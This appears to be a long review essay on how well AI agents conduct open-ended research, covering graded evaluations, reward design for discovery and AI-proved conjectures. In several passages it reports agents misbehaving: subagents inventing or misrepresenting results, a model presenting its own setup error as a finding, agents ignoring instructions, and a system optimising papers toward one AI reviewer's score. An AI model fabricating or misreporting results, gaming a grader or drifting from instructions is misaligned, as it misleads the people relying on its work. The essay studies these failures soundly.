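The two questions came from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, one of the largest AI conferences. One question, about language model personas, was how a model's character traits are structured and how well people can control them. It came from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer be reliable. It came from a team that included researchers at the University of Toronto.

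Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had five days, $3,000 for model calls, additional credit for graphics processors, and web access. It could ask another copy of the model to review its drafts and send them to three outside AI reviewing tools. People fixed a fault in the scaffold, added a sixth day after the agents had submitted weak drafts, and asked for a more readable rewrite, but they gave no advice specific to either question.

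The authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

David Africa, who graded the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who graded the other paper, objected that the agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed there.

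The agents did much better at engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and wrote literature reviews that impressed both graders. When four rented processors kept crashing, the agent working on changed data traced the problem to a missing directory and fixed it. Before the test, nine of the eleven coauthors who answered had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The coauthors also gave a median 30% chance that the papers would earn at least a weak accept.

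The agents were also fairly honest. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant reward gaming. When new results seemed to reverse the negative finding about changed data, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. The personas agent tested its method against a rival with the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. Subagents (helpers started by the main agent) invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent caught it each time. These agents behaved much better than those Ríos-García and colleagues studied, which often left contradictions unresolved.

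### Giving up too early

These agents dropped promising ideas after weak tests. Both graders noted that the agents' early hypotheses resembled the graders' own first approaches. But the agents tested them on small sets of artificial or hand-picked examples and treated each failure as conclusive. The personas paper relied mainly on five traits the agent chose by hand.

A small test can easily miss a real effect. In a made-up example, a signal detects changed data 60% of the time, and an agent tries it on 20 cases in which guessing would be right half the time. The agent would need 15 right answers to rule out luck at the usual 5% level, and it would get that many only about 13% of the time. If it tested six independent signals like this, it would have a 45% chance of missing all six. The agents also started with their most ambitious hypotheses, so each hasty rejection left them with a less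 interesting one.

Kirgis and colleagues describe this as poor judgement about what publishable research requires. They also say the agents lacked creativity in solving problems, which was clearest in how they used criticism. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. At the end, the reviewer of the personas paper still objected that the traits were hand-picked. The agent could have chosen traits systematically and rerun the experiment, but it only described the problem.

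The agents also didn't backtrack far enough. The one working on changed data rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours, then spent the remaining 100-plus hours on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked for couldn't exist. It could have asked a new subagent with no knowledge of the failed attempts for another approach, but it rarely did this, even though it routinely used subagents for other work.

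Neither agent managed its budget well. The personas agent spent just over a third of its model-call budget, and the other spent about 40%. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models have learned from human writing how long research takes people, and so underestimate how much an agent can do in a few hours.

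Finally, the agents drifted from their instructions. The rules required 48 hours of exploration before writing, unless a subagent judged that less was enough. The personas agent planned 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

The coauthors disagree about whether the main problem was a lack of creativity. Some blame faulty reasoning, or "epistemic lock-in", in which an agent commits to an early conclusion and can't make good use of later feedback. The diagnosis matters for training, because practice at generating alternatives would help an agent that can't think of any, but a locked-in agent needs practice at abandoning its own work. The good hypotheses at the start are evidence for lock-in, since they show that the same model could produce ideas before it had committed to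 a conclusion. An easy test would be to give a fresh copy of the model the failed results and ask it for a new plan.

### Objections to the shadow evaluations

The scaffold may partly explain the agents' failures. Team members Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan summarised the study in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. One reader replied that budgeting time and deciding when to stop exploring seem to depend on the whole scaffold, not just the model. Two-thirds of the surveyed coauthors also thought the scaffold might explain a failed run.

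To check, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the changed-data project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's Codex. This agent found a real dataset in which conditions had changed, which was better than the artificial changes Claude had mostly used. But its experiments were still too small, and it made no new contribution. It also mismanaged its money in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying hypotheses, so it had little left to test the best one properly.

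The team had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the OpenClaw scaffold after two pilot runs. Fable made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none seemed to fix the main problems. So the failures don't come from one bad scaffold, though a scaffold designed for research might still prevent some of them.

The sample is only two questions and five runs, including the pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the study. The core team acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. However, the agents' own AI reviewer, which had no stake in the debate, also rejected the papers.

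More importantly, no person did the same task under the same conditions. The original authors worked for months and used far more computing, and a good doctoral student given six days might also have written a paper that deserved rejection. The grades show that the agents fell well short of a conference paper, but not that they did worse than people would have in the same time. But more time probably wouldn't have helped these agents much, since they left most of their money unspent and the graders objected mainly to their choices.

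Kirgis and colleagues mention similar work by Ahmed and colleagues (2026) in the natural sciences, in which specialised agents write full papers and experts compare them with the original papers. These experts did not write the originals, so they have less reason to favour the original approach. But the originals are already public, so a model may have read the answer.

### Papers that AI reviewers like

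The AI reviewers noticed many of the real problems, so their scores might be useful as a reward for training. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, but caution that both papers were bad, so the reviewers may have been rejecting everything rather than telling good papers from bad ones.

In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) describe a Google system of the same name that starts from a published paper and tries to beat its method. The system looks for the method's limitations, proposes ideas to address them, and tests these ideas on part of the data before running the full experiments. It then removes components one at a time to find out which ones matter. After the system drafts a paper, an AI reviewer called ScholarPeer criticises the draft, and another agent runs new experiments to answer the criticism.

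People chose the problems, which came from 107 papers accepted at three leading AI conferences. ScientistTwo beat the published method on 86 of them. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains account for much of the average. The published papers also provided working code and an established way to measure success, neither of which the agents in the shadow evaluations had.

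Nam and colleagues had two AI reviewers rate the resulting papers. ScholarPeer had already helped to improve them, while the Stanford Agentic Reviewer played no part in the process. These are the average ratings out of 10 for the two larger groups of papers:

| Papers | ScholarPeer | Stanford reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, by people | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| ScientistTwo on the same set of problems | 7.3 | 5.6 |
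| ICML 2026 spotlights, by people | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| ScientistTwo on the same set of problems | 7.6 | 5.7 |

The reviewer that helped ScientistTwo rated it well ahead, but the other reviewer rated it level with ordinary conference papers and behind spotlights, the papers a conference singles out as especially good. Even the second rating is too favorable, because the averages leave out the 21 problems on which ScientistTwo failed.

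When a system keeps revising papers to satisfy one reviewer, that reviewer's scores can rise while another's fall. On the ICML problems, the first round of revision raised the share of papers that the Stanford reviewer would accept from 49.0% to 73.5%. A second round raised ScholarPeer's average score from 6.9 to 7.6, but the Stanford reviewer's acceptance rate fell to 69.4%. The first round probably fixed real problems, while the second seems to have raised ScholarPeer's score more than it improved the papers.

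Claude Opus 4.8 failed both shadow evaluations, but it was also one of the two models behind ScientistTwo. This partly supports the objection about scaffolds, because the agents in the shadow evaluations mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats, while ScientistTwo has a stage that runs experiments in response. But the judges also differed. In the shadow evaluations, the Stanford reviewer was the most lenient tool available, and it recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts later rejected. Until human experts grade ScientistTwo's papers, nobody can tell how much of its success comes from the scaffold and how much from an easier problem and a more lenient judge.

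An audit of 50 of its papers also found errors that reviewers can miss. Before corrections, only 39 papers described a method that matched their code, and 19 of about 1,840 references didn't exist. After other agents checked and corrected the papers, the audit found neither problem in the 49 that remained. Checking a paper against its code is a well-defined task, and agents can apparently do it reliably when the scaffold requires it.

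AI reviewers sometimes give AI-written papers low scores. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) gave 15 research proposals to four systems, including both versions of The AI Scientist. Three AI reviewers gave the four systems' papers average scores between 1.00 and 1.87 out of 5. Papers from FARS, a commercial system, averaged between 2.14 and 2.47, though FARS had an advantage because its developer had published the proposals. The scores from one reviewer, GPT-5.4, agreed only weakly with those from the other two.

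In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents had to choose the question as well. Two AI reviewers read each of the five resulting papers twice. Gemini 4 Argon considered all of them good enough for a workshop but none clearly good enough for a main conference, and Muse Wonder judged all of them below main-conference level. Both gave high marks for correctness (4.4 and 3.8 out of 5) and lower ones for novelty (3.0 and 2.2) and generality (2.6 and 2.0). In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the design of the study, so an agent that picks such questions will usually be right but will add little to what readers already know.

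### A paper written with people

In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) describe Sakana's newer system, which can work alone or with researchers. They used an early version to produce a paper that human reviewers accepted as a talk at ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. The paper received a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject.

The paper is about error diffusion, an old way to train a neural network. The standard method passes detailed error signals backwards through the network, while error diffusion broadcasts one signal to all the neurons, which may be closer to how brains learn. The researchers chose this topic and wrote rules for valid solutions, which banned disguised versions of the standard method. The system then extended error diffusion from two categories to many. The extended method reached 96.7% accuracy on handwritten digits and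 61.7% on a harder set of small photographs. People then moved the method to training agents by reinforcement learning, and the system adapted it.

Before submission, people checked the code, figures and references. They removed citations that didn't support the claims and added missing ones, including the original work on error diffusion. The draft claimed that the new method significantly beat the standard one, and they changed this to say that the two performed about equally. Trehan and Chopra had also needed to correct overstated results, so the problem remained after at least one new generation of models.

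Lange and colleagues describe the human edits as limited. Before submission, people added text equal to 17.5% of the draft's length and deleted 10.7%. After acceptance, they added another 32.8%, including some new results, and deleted 15.6%. The system did a large share of the research, but people made the main choices and caught errors that could have misled readers.

Its most interesting autonomous project improved Doc-to-LoRA, a method that turns a document into a small set of changes to a language model's weights, so the model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. Doc-to-LoRA processes long documents in pieces, and the facts from different pieces interfere with one another. Each test document contained up to four hidden numbers, and the model had to report one of them.

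The system had 40 rounds to improve the score. Redesigning the network or adding training objectives never got accuracy above 51.7%. Selecting pieces of text based on the question raised it to 90.8%, and two smaller changes raised it to 98.0%. The resulting paper concluded that the difficulty lay in selecting the right piece rather than in storing the facts. This is a real explanation, and the system supported it by testing the alternatives. But because the improved method selects text after seeing the question, it has to keep the document and process it again for each new question. The score didn't account for this extra storage and processing, and a researcher who wanted a model to absorb a document once might not call the result an improvement.

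### Have better models closed the gap?

Lange and colleagues also ran their system on five research tasks, using a range of models and four coding scaffolds, in 70 projects overall. Newer models tended to get higher scores from an AI reviewer, while changing the coding scaffold made little difference. All the projects used the same software to organise the research, so the test didn't measure how much that software matters. The reviewer's scores tracked the methods' measured results only loosely, with a correlation of 0.44.

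The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and drafting short articles. In February 2026, one of its researchers tried to hand some of his tasks to AI, which failed all of them. By October, Epoch was giving six models 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. People graded the work against the standard they expect of staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average.

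A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that six models, including newer versions of both leaders, still didn't meet the standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is another reason to be careful with AI reviewers' ratings of AI papers.

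Agents have improved fastest at engineering. In Trehan and Chopra's projects, a slow training run was enough to make an agent abandon the plan, while the agents in the shadow evaluations ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly everything that broke. Anthropic's test of research decisions showed that models have also become better at choosing a single next step, but a project requires many such choices. If a project took 50 decisions and an agent got each one right 98% of the time, it would get all 50 right only about 36% of the time. People make mistakes too, so finishing a project depends on noticing mistakes and going back to fix them, and agents have improved much less at that.

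Such a mistake ended up in the report from one of Epoch's October tasks. GPT-6 Astra set the token budget too low in a pilot experiment on other models, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. Every number in that report could be accurate and the code could run perfectly, so checking the paper against the code wouldn't reveal the error. A reviewer would also have to check whether the experiment's setup caused the failures.

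## Can training on known patterns lead to new theories?

In all their projects so far, the agents have answered questions within a framework that people had already built. Some of the most important research replaces the framework, as Copernicus did when he put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits. Training on past research may help least with this kind of work.

### When the verdict takes centuries

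In his essay, Dwarkesh Patel contrasts big new theories with code and mathematics, where each attempt can be checked quickly. A theory of nature can take centuries to confirm or reject, and until then the evidence may favour the wrong theory.

His main example is Copernicus, who published his Sun-centred theory in 1543. If the Earth goes round the Sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year, an effect called parallax. The ancient Greeks had rejected an earlier Sun-centred theory because they saw no such shift, and nobody measured one until Friedrich Bessel in 1838. Copernicus's predictions were also no more accurate than those of Ptolemy, whose Earth-centred theory was by then about 1,400 years old.

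Suppose an AI system in 1543 had to predict where Mars would appear, with a higher reward for a smaller error. In the simplest version of Copernicus's theory, Mars and the Earth circle the Sun at steady speeds. Subtracting the Earth's position from that of Mars gives the position of Mars as seen from the Earth:

(R cos ωt − r cos Ωt, R sin ωt − r sin Ωt)

Here R and r are the distances of Mars and the Earth from the Sun, ω and Ω are the speeds at which they go round it, and t is the time. In the simplest version of Ptolemy's theory, Mars moves on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre moves round the Earth on a large circle. If the large circle has radius R and speed ω, the epicycle has radius r and speed Ω, and the starting points are chosen correctly, the expression is exactly the same. The two theories give the same predictions for every night, so they would earn the same reward.

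Real planets don't move in circles at steady speeds, so both astronomers added corrections, and Patel says Copernicus's full theory was less accurate. In a made-up example, a model makes four attempts with average errors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 degrees, and only the last has a moving Earth. If the reward is minus the error, GRPO gives the last attempt an advantage of −1.34, nearly as bad as the −1.41 for the worst attempt at the night photography task. Over many rounds, the model would stop proposing a moving Earth, and GRPO can't reinforce an idea that no longer appears. The model would probably learn to add epicycles instead, because enough of them can fit almost any regular path.

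Patel's example of Neptune and Vulcan shows that a pattern can succeed once and then fail in what looks like the same situation. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there. Mercury was straying too. Its elliptical orbit turned by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century more than Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers looked for another unseen planet, which they called Vulcan, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, explained the extra turning.

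Looking for Vulcan was still sensible. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Nielsen mentions the Pioneer spacecraft, which in the 1990s were not quite where they should have been. The accepted explanation is that they gave off slightly more heat in one direction than in the other, though some people had hoped the anomaly would lead to a new theory of gravity. Nielsen reckons that about 99.9% of such anomalies have an ordinary cause. A model that always assumed an ordinary cause would therefore almost always be right, so rewarding it for average accuracy would teach it to miss discoveries like general relativity.

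Sometimes better measurements make a good idea look worse. In 1815, the chemist William Prout suggested that the weights of all elements are whole multiples of hydrogen's, but chlorine's was measured at 35.5. Some of his followers blamed impurities, but chemists could not remove any by chemical reactions. Others proposed that the weights were multiples of a half, until a more careful measurement gave 35.46, which didn't fit either. It took most of a century to discover that chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms that behave alike chemically but differ in weight. About three quarters of them weigh close to 35 and the rest close to 37, though neither weight is exactly a whole number, and the average is about 35.5. A reward for fitting the data would have counted against Prout's idea throughout that time, and a little more each time chemists improved their methods.

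### Would a better reward have chosen Copernicus?

One reply is that accuracy alone is a poor basis for rewarding a theory, because scientists also value simplicity, the unification of separate facts, and predictions of things nobody has seen yet. A reward could include all of these, and a model trained to judge ideas could estimate them without waiting for new observations.

Patel grants that there was one good reason to prefer Copernicus in 1543. Planets sometimes seem to move backwards for a few weeks. In Copernicus's theory this has to happen, because the Earth overtakes them or they overtake the Earth, but Ptolemy had to arrange it separately for each planet. A training reward could measure this difference by counting the independent numbers that the theories need in their simple versions. Ptolemy's needs two speeds and a ratio of circle sizes for each of the five known planets, plus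 the speed of the Sun, which makes 16. Copernicus's needs six speeds and five distances relative to the Earth's, which makes 11. Ptolemy's five extra numbers are all the length of the year, which his theory includes in every planet's motion without explaining why.

But anyone could have measured simplicity by counting circles instead. Ptolemy had let the planets speed up and slow down along their circles. Copernicus thought this was wrong in principle and replaced the changes in speed with additional small circles, so his full theory had more circles than Ptolemy's.

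Tycho Brahe's system of 1588 complicates things further. In it, the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth, so it needs the same 11 numbers as Copernicus's. Different rewards would have favoured different theories at different dates:

| Reward for... | Theory it favours | From |
|---|---|---|
| accurate positions | Ptolemy or neither | 1543 |
| fewest circles | Ptolemy | 1543 |
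| fewest independent numbers | Copernicus, then a tie with Brahe | 1543 |
| predicting the phases of Venus | Copernicus and Brahe | 1610 |
| explaining planets, falling bodies and tides together | Copernicus, as improved by Kepler and Newton | 1687 |
| predicting stellar parallax | Copernicus | 1838 |

The reply therefore works only in part. A reward for simplicity could have led an AI system to propose that the planets circle the Sun nearly 300 years before anyone measured parallax. But someone would have had to choose the right measure of simplicity, and we know which measure was right because we know which theory turned out to be correct. A reward for unification could even have backfired at first. In 1543 the accepted physics of falling bodies assumed a motionless Earth, so a judge that rewarded agreement with the rest of science would have given Copernicus's theory a lower score.

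A trained judge has the same problem. One trained on what astronomers praised before 1543 would also have learned their physics. Today's language models are trained on texts that say Copernicus's theory was eventually accepted, so asking them to compare the two theories is not a fair test, though a model trained only on old texts might allow one.

Patel's history also provides a good argument against him. Most astronomers accepted that the Earth moves long before parallax was measured in 1838. James Bradley had found other evidence in the 1720s, in the way starlight seems to tilt as the Earth travels. Patel himself says that science advances before decisive tests arrive, through judgement that nobody can spell out well enough to turn into a reward. But astronomers were responding to something available at the time, and models can learn tacit skills from enough examples. History contains perhaps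 a few dozen revolutions of this size, which is far too few for reinforcement learning. Invented worlds like ARIA's could supply more, because their designers know the right theory from the start. However, nobody has shown that revising theories in invented worlds makes a model better at revising them in the real one.

Some signals also arrive quickly. Nielsen points out that Einstein noticed a problem with Newton's gravity almost as soon as he had special relativity. In special relativity no influence can travel faster than light, but in Newton's theory gravity acts instantly. Einstein could find this contradiction without a new instrument, and he could later check his new theory against the unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds per century, which astronomers had already measured. A model could practise searching for contradictions between successful theories, and a logical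 contradiction is fairly easy to verify. This pattern would not have helped Prout, who needed an instrument that could separate atoms by weight.

### When the goal changes during the work

Even quick feedback may not help if it measures the wrong thing. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that the goals of an investigation change as results come in, so the right reward changes too. A system with a fixed reward will tend to throw away results that should have changed the reward. They limit the argument to natural science, and accept that AI can work much more independently in mathematics, where a checker can find errors in seconds.

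The main example is the search for solid materials that conduct lithium ions well enough to replace the liquid in batteries. Suppose an agent is rewarded for how closely its simulations agree with experiments. It predicts a conductivity of 10 for one material, but the measured value is 2. For a second material, it predicts 3 and the measured value is 3. The agent earns a higher reward for the second material, but there is more to learn from the first, because the simulation must be leaving out something important. Perhaps the ions get stuck at the boundaries between crystal grains. An agent trained on this reward would learn to prefer familiar materials that it can already simulate accurately.

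In 1982, while studying aluminium alloys, Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Other scientists were hostile for years, but the pattern was real, and it led to a new class of materials called quasicrystals and a Nobel Prize in 2011. Bisht and colleagues think a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have dismissed the pattern. Rewarding the model for finding stronger alloys would not have encouraged it to re-examine the pattern.

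The argument is strong against narrow rewards but weaker against reinforcement learning in general. A chess player changes plans many times in a game, though the reward for winning stays the same. Similarly, an agent rewarded for a working battery can decide halfway through to improve its simulation, if that is the best way to get the battery working. Its plans can change freely as long as the final reward is broad enough. The trade-off is that broader rewards come later and make it harder to tell which steps helped.

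Shechtman's case is harder because the discovery had little to do with the original purpose. To make such a discovery, a system would need a standing reason to pursue surprises for their own sake. Simon's surprise heuristic provides one, but the yeast laboratory at Chalmers shows that a system can follow up one failed prediction and still ignore a stranger result in its control. Bisht and colleagues recommend keeping a lasting record of beliefs in which an anomaly can create a new hypothesis. Takahara and Mizoguchi's protocol includes such a record, but it is unclear whether an agent would recognise which anomalies deserve a new hypothesis.

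### How training narrows a model's ideas

When reinforcement learning makes a behaviour more common, it also creates more chances to reinforce that behaviour. Developers want this when a problem has one right answer, but in research it can lead a model to keep proposing a few safe ideas.

If a safe idea always scores 0.5, and a risky one scores 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, the risky idea averages only 0.1. Training that maximises the average reward will therefore teach the model to propose only safe ideas. But a laboratory that can test a hundred ideas needs only one great one, so it would do better with risky ideas, because a hundred of them are almost certain to include at least one that scores 1.

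Si and colleagues saw something like this when they used experimental results as rewards. In each round, their model wrote 128 ideas for training a small language model. The average score rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds, but the best score in each round showed no clear upward trend. Many of the ideas were versions of two stock suggestions, swapping one standard component for another or averaging saved copies of the small model. These made up 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end.

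The model's reasoning also got shorter. Ideas that followed long reasoning tended to be complicated, and complicated ideas often failed to run, which gave them a score of 0. The reward therefore partly discouraged ambitious ideas, though a better programming agent might have reduced this effect. Si and colleagues tried penalizing similar ideas and rewarding longer answers, but neither helped noticeably in the first rounds, so they stopped those runs early.

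They had more success with an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's, in which Claude or GPT-5 wrote new ideas without any change to its weights. Some ideas combined earlier successes, and others were deliberately different. On the first problem, the search cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human recipe took only 2.1. On a second problem, training a small model in mathematics, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. The search used much stronger models than the reinforcement learning did, so the comparison doesn't prove that search is the better method.

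Bisht and colleagues tested whether models from different companies propose similar hypotheses. They gave about a hundred papers in materials science and biology to 12 leading models from four developers, and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. In materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, while ten from ten different models contained 3.6. In biology, the number rose from 2.6 to 3.1. Ten scientists who had read the same paper might also propose similar hypotheses, so these figures need a human comparison. Even so, they make it doubtful that a laboratory can get much variety by asking several companies' models the same question.

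Bisht and colleagues blame preference training, which rewards answers that most human raters like. But all the models were also trained on much the same literature, and the experiment can't separate these two possible causes.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Narrowing would matter less if reinforcement learning also gave models new abilities. Researchers can test this by measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more likely, pass@1 should rise while pass@256 stays flat or falls.

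Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a small model with a version of it trained by GRPO. On 120 competition mathematics problems, training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the original model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two preferred different next tokens. The two differed at only about 4% of tokens, but using the trained model's choices there recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did in their experiment, recovered 35%.

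So this training mainly taught the model a small number of choices, and the original model could do the rest. These choices mattered, because simply making the original model favour its most likely answers brought no consistent gain on these problems. The trained model had also lost some variety. In 256 attempts it solved 61.4% of the problems, while the mixture of the two models solved 67.5%.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning with the GRPO algorithm lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by half a point on average. One cause is that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. For each model, they found problems near the limit of what it could solve in 256 attempts.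 In each of three rounds, they showed the model a teacher's worked reasoning for 20 of these problems before returning to GRPO. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models.

This is good evidence that training can extend what a model can do, but a teacher supplied the missing step. On a problem that nobody has solved, the model would have to find that step by itself at least once.

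### Rewarding the best attempt

Some researchers have changed the reward so that it favours one excellent attempt over many decent ones. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a model on a single unsolved problem, and care only about the best solution it ever finds. Instead of the average reward, they maximise

J = ln E[e^(βR)]

where R is the reward, E means the average over attempts, and β sets how much the best attempts count. With β = 10, the safe idea from the earlier example gets J = 5.0 and the risky one gets 7.7, so training prefers the risky idea. When β is close to zero, the preference is the same as with an ordinary average. Their method also starts new attempts from earlier solutions, mostly good ones, but with a bonus for those it has seldom tried to build on.

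This approach set records on several tasks, at a cost of about $500 per problem. One of its GPU kernels ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry on the same processor. In mathematics, it lowered the best known bound for a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876.

*CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a curiosity bonus to this kind of training. A second network learns to predict how the model's internal state will change as it writes. A token gets the bonus if it wasn't the model's most likely token and the change is hard to predict. Compared with the same training without curiosity, the average result improved on five of six mathematical problems and matched the best reported result on the sixth. The programs were also more varied, although Feng and colleagues caution that varied code doesn't necessarily contain new ideas.

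Judging by both methods, narrowing seems to come more from the usual objective than from reinforcement learning itself. Both also depend on a numerical score that someone chose beforehand. They can keep a strange approach in use for longer, but they don't change the problem.

### Searching without a goal

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that pursuing an ambitious goal can make it harder to reach, because the stepping stones to a great discovery seldom resemble it. Early computers depended on vacuum tubes, but the inventors of vacuum tubes weren't trying to build computers. Someone who judged nineteenth-century inventions by how well they computed would have discarded the vacuum tube.

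Their evidence includes a 2011 experiment with simulated robots in a maze, where some dead ends came close to the exit. When the researchers bred robots for how near they got to the exit, 3 of 40 runs succeeded, because the robots kept piling into the dead ends. They then ignored the exit and bred robots for finishing somewhere new. That succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. The novelty of a robot x was its average distance from the k most similar robots so far:

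novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ distance(x, neighbour i)

Stanley and Lehman call this novelty search. It is a form of divergent search, which collects many different results instead of moving towards one. Their argument applies to goals so distant that nobody can tell whether a step leads closer to them. They don't object to modest goals, where the next step is clear.

The main difficulty in rewarding AI research agents for novelty is measuring how different two hypotheses are. The distance between two robots' final positions in a maze is easy to measure, but two hypotheses can use different words for the same idea. A maze also has walls, so a robot that keeps finding new places must eventually find the exit. The space of possible hypotheses has no such limits, and most new hypotheses are worthless. Divergent search also takes many attempts, which would be very expensive in a laboratory. A sensible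 compromise would be to reward novelty only among ideas that pass some minimum test, such as explaining the existing data.

Human science has a similar problem. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They found that AI adoption was associated with a 4.6% fall in the range of topics scientists study, as work moved towards areas with plenty of data. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations, but ambitious scientists may have adopted AI sooner, so these two figures don't measure AI's effect on a career. The data also cover several eras of AI, including the years before language models, so they are limited evidence about autonomous agents.

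A tool can also widen a field if it supplies data where there was none. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied how AlphaFold's predictions have changed research on proteins. Basic research on proteins that previously had no known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. Hill and Stein found no such shift in early drug development.

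### New proofs of old conjectures

In 2026, models solved several famous problems on which every familiar idea had failed. The models should have failed too if they could only recombine familiar ideas.

One was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles made of many rules, each linking two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. In some of these puzzles, 99% of the rules can hold at once, and in others at most 1% can. The conjecture implies that telling the two kinds apart is as hard as solving a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October.

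In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She wrote that the eventual proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a few spot checks can reveal errors. Proofs in this area need codes with very particular properties, and Moshkovitz had expected a proof based on a more natural code. She found the paper horribly written and almost impossible to read without AI help. When it came out, hardly anyone had understood it, although it had a Lean certificate.

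OpenAI's proof is strong evidence against the view that models trained on existing mathematics can't produce new constructions. But people were producing them in the same area at the same time. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists heard rumours of the proof and rushed out a milestone of their own. According to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), a Chinese news report, Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students proved a weaker conjecture, also using a new code. Any solution to these problems may require inventing a code, and OpenAI's model invented one good enough to prove the stronger result.

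The other case came in May, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Erdős had made in 1946. The conjecture is about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a plane. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles with a shared side. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, the highest possible count grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements in which the count grows faster than he conjectured. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and that human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

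Mathematicians were impressed, but they disagreed about how original the result was. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), Daniel Litt called it the first result an AI had produced on its own that he found "exciting in itself". In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said the model had not invented anything fundamentally new and "just executed like an amazing mathematician". It used existing tools on a problem they had not been applied to before.

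Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard suggested that people also hadn't found the answer because they believed the conjecture was true. If so, the model did well partly because it searched where the experts weren't looking. Bisht and colleagues would predict the opposite from a model drawn towards consensus, though they exempt mathematics from their argument.

Both results address problems that Khot and Erdős had stated precisely, so researchers could recognise a solution. Producing a new theory is a somewhat different achievement. Copernicus also worked on a well-known problem, predicting the positions of the planets, but his predictions were no more accurate than the old ones. His theory was valuable because it raised questions that nobody had been asking, such as what keeps the planets moving round the Sun.

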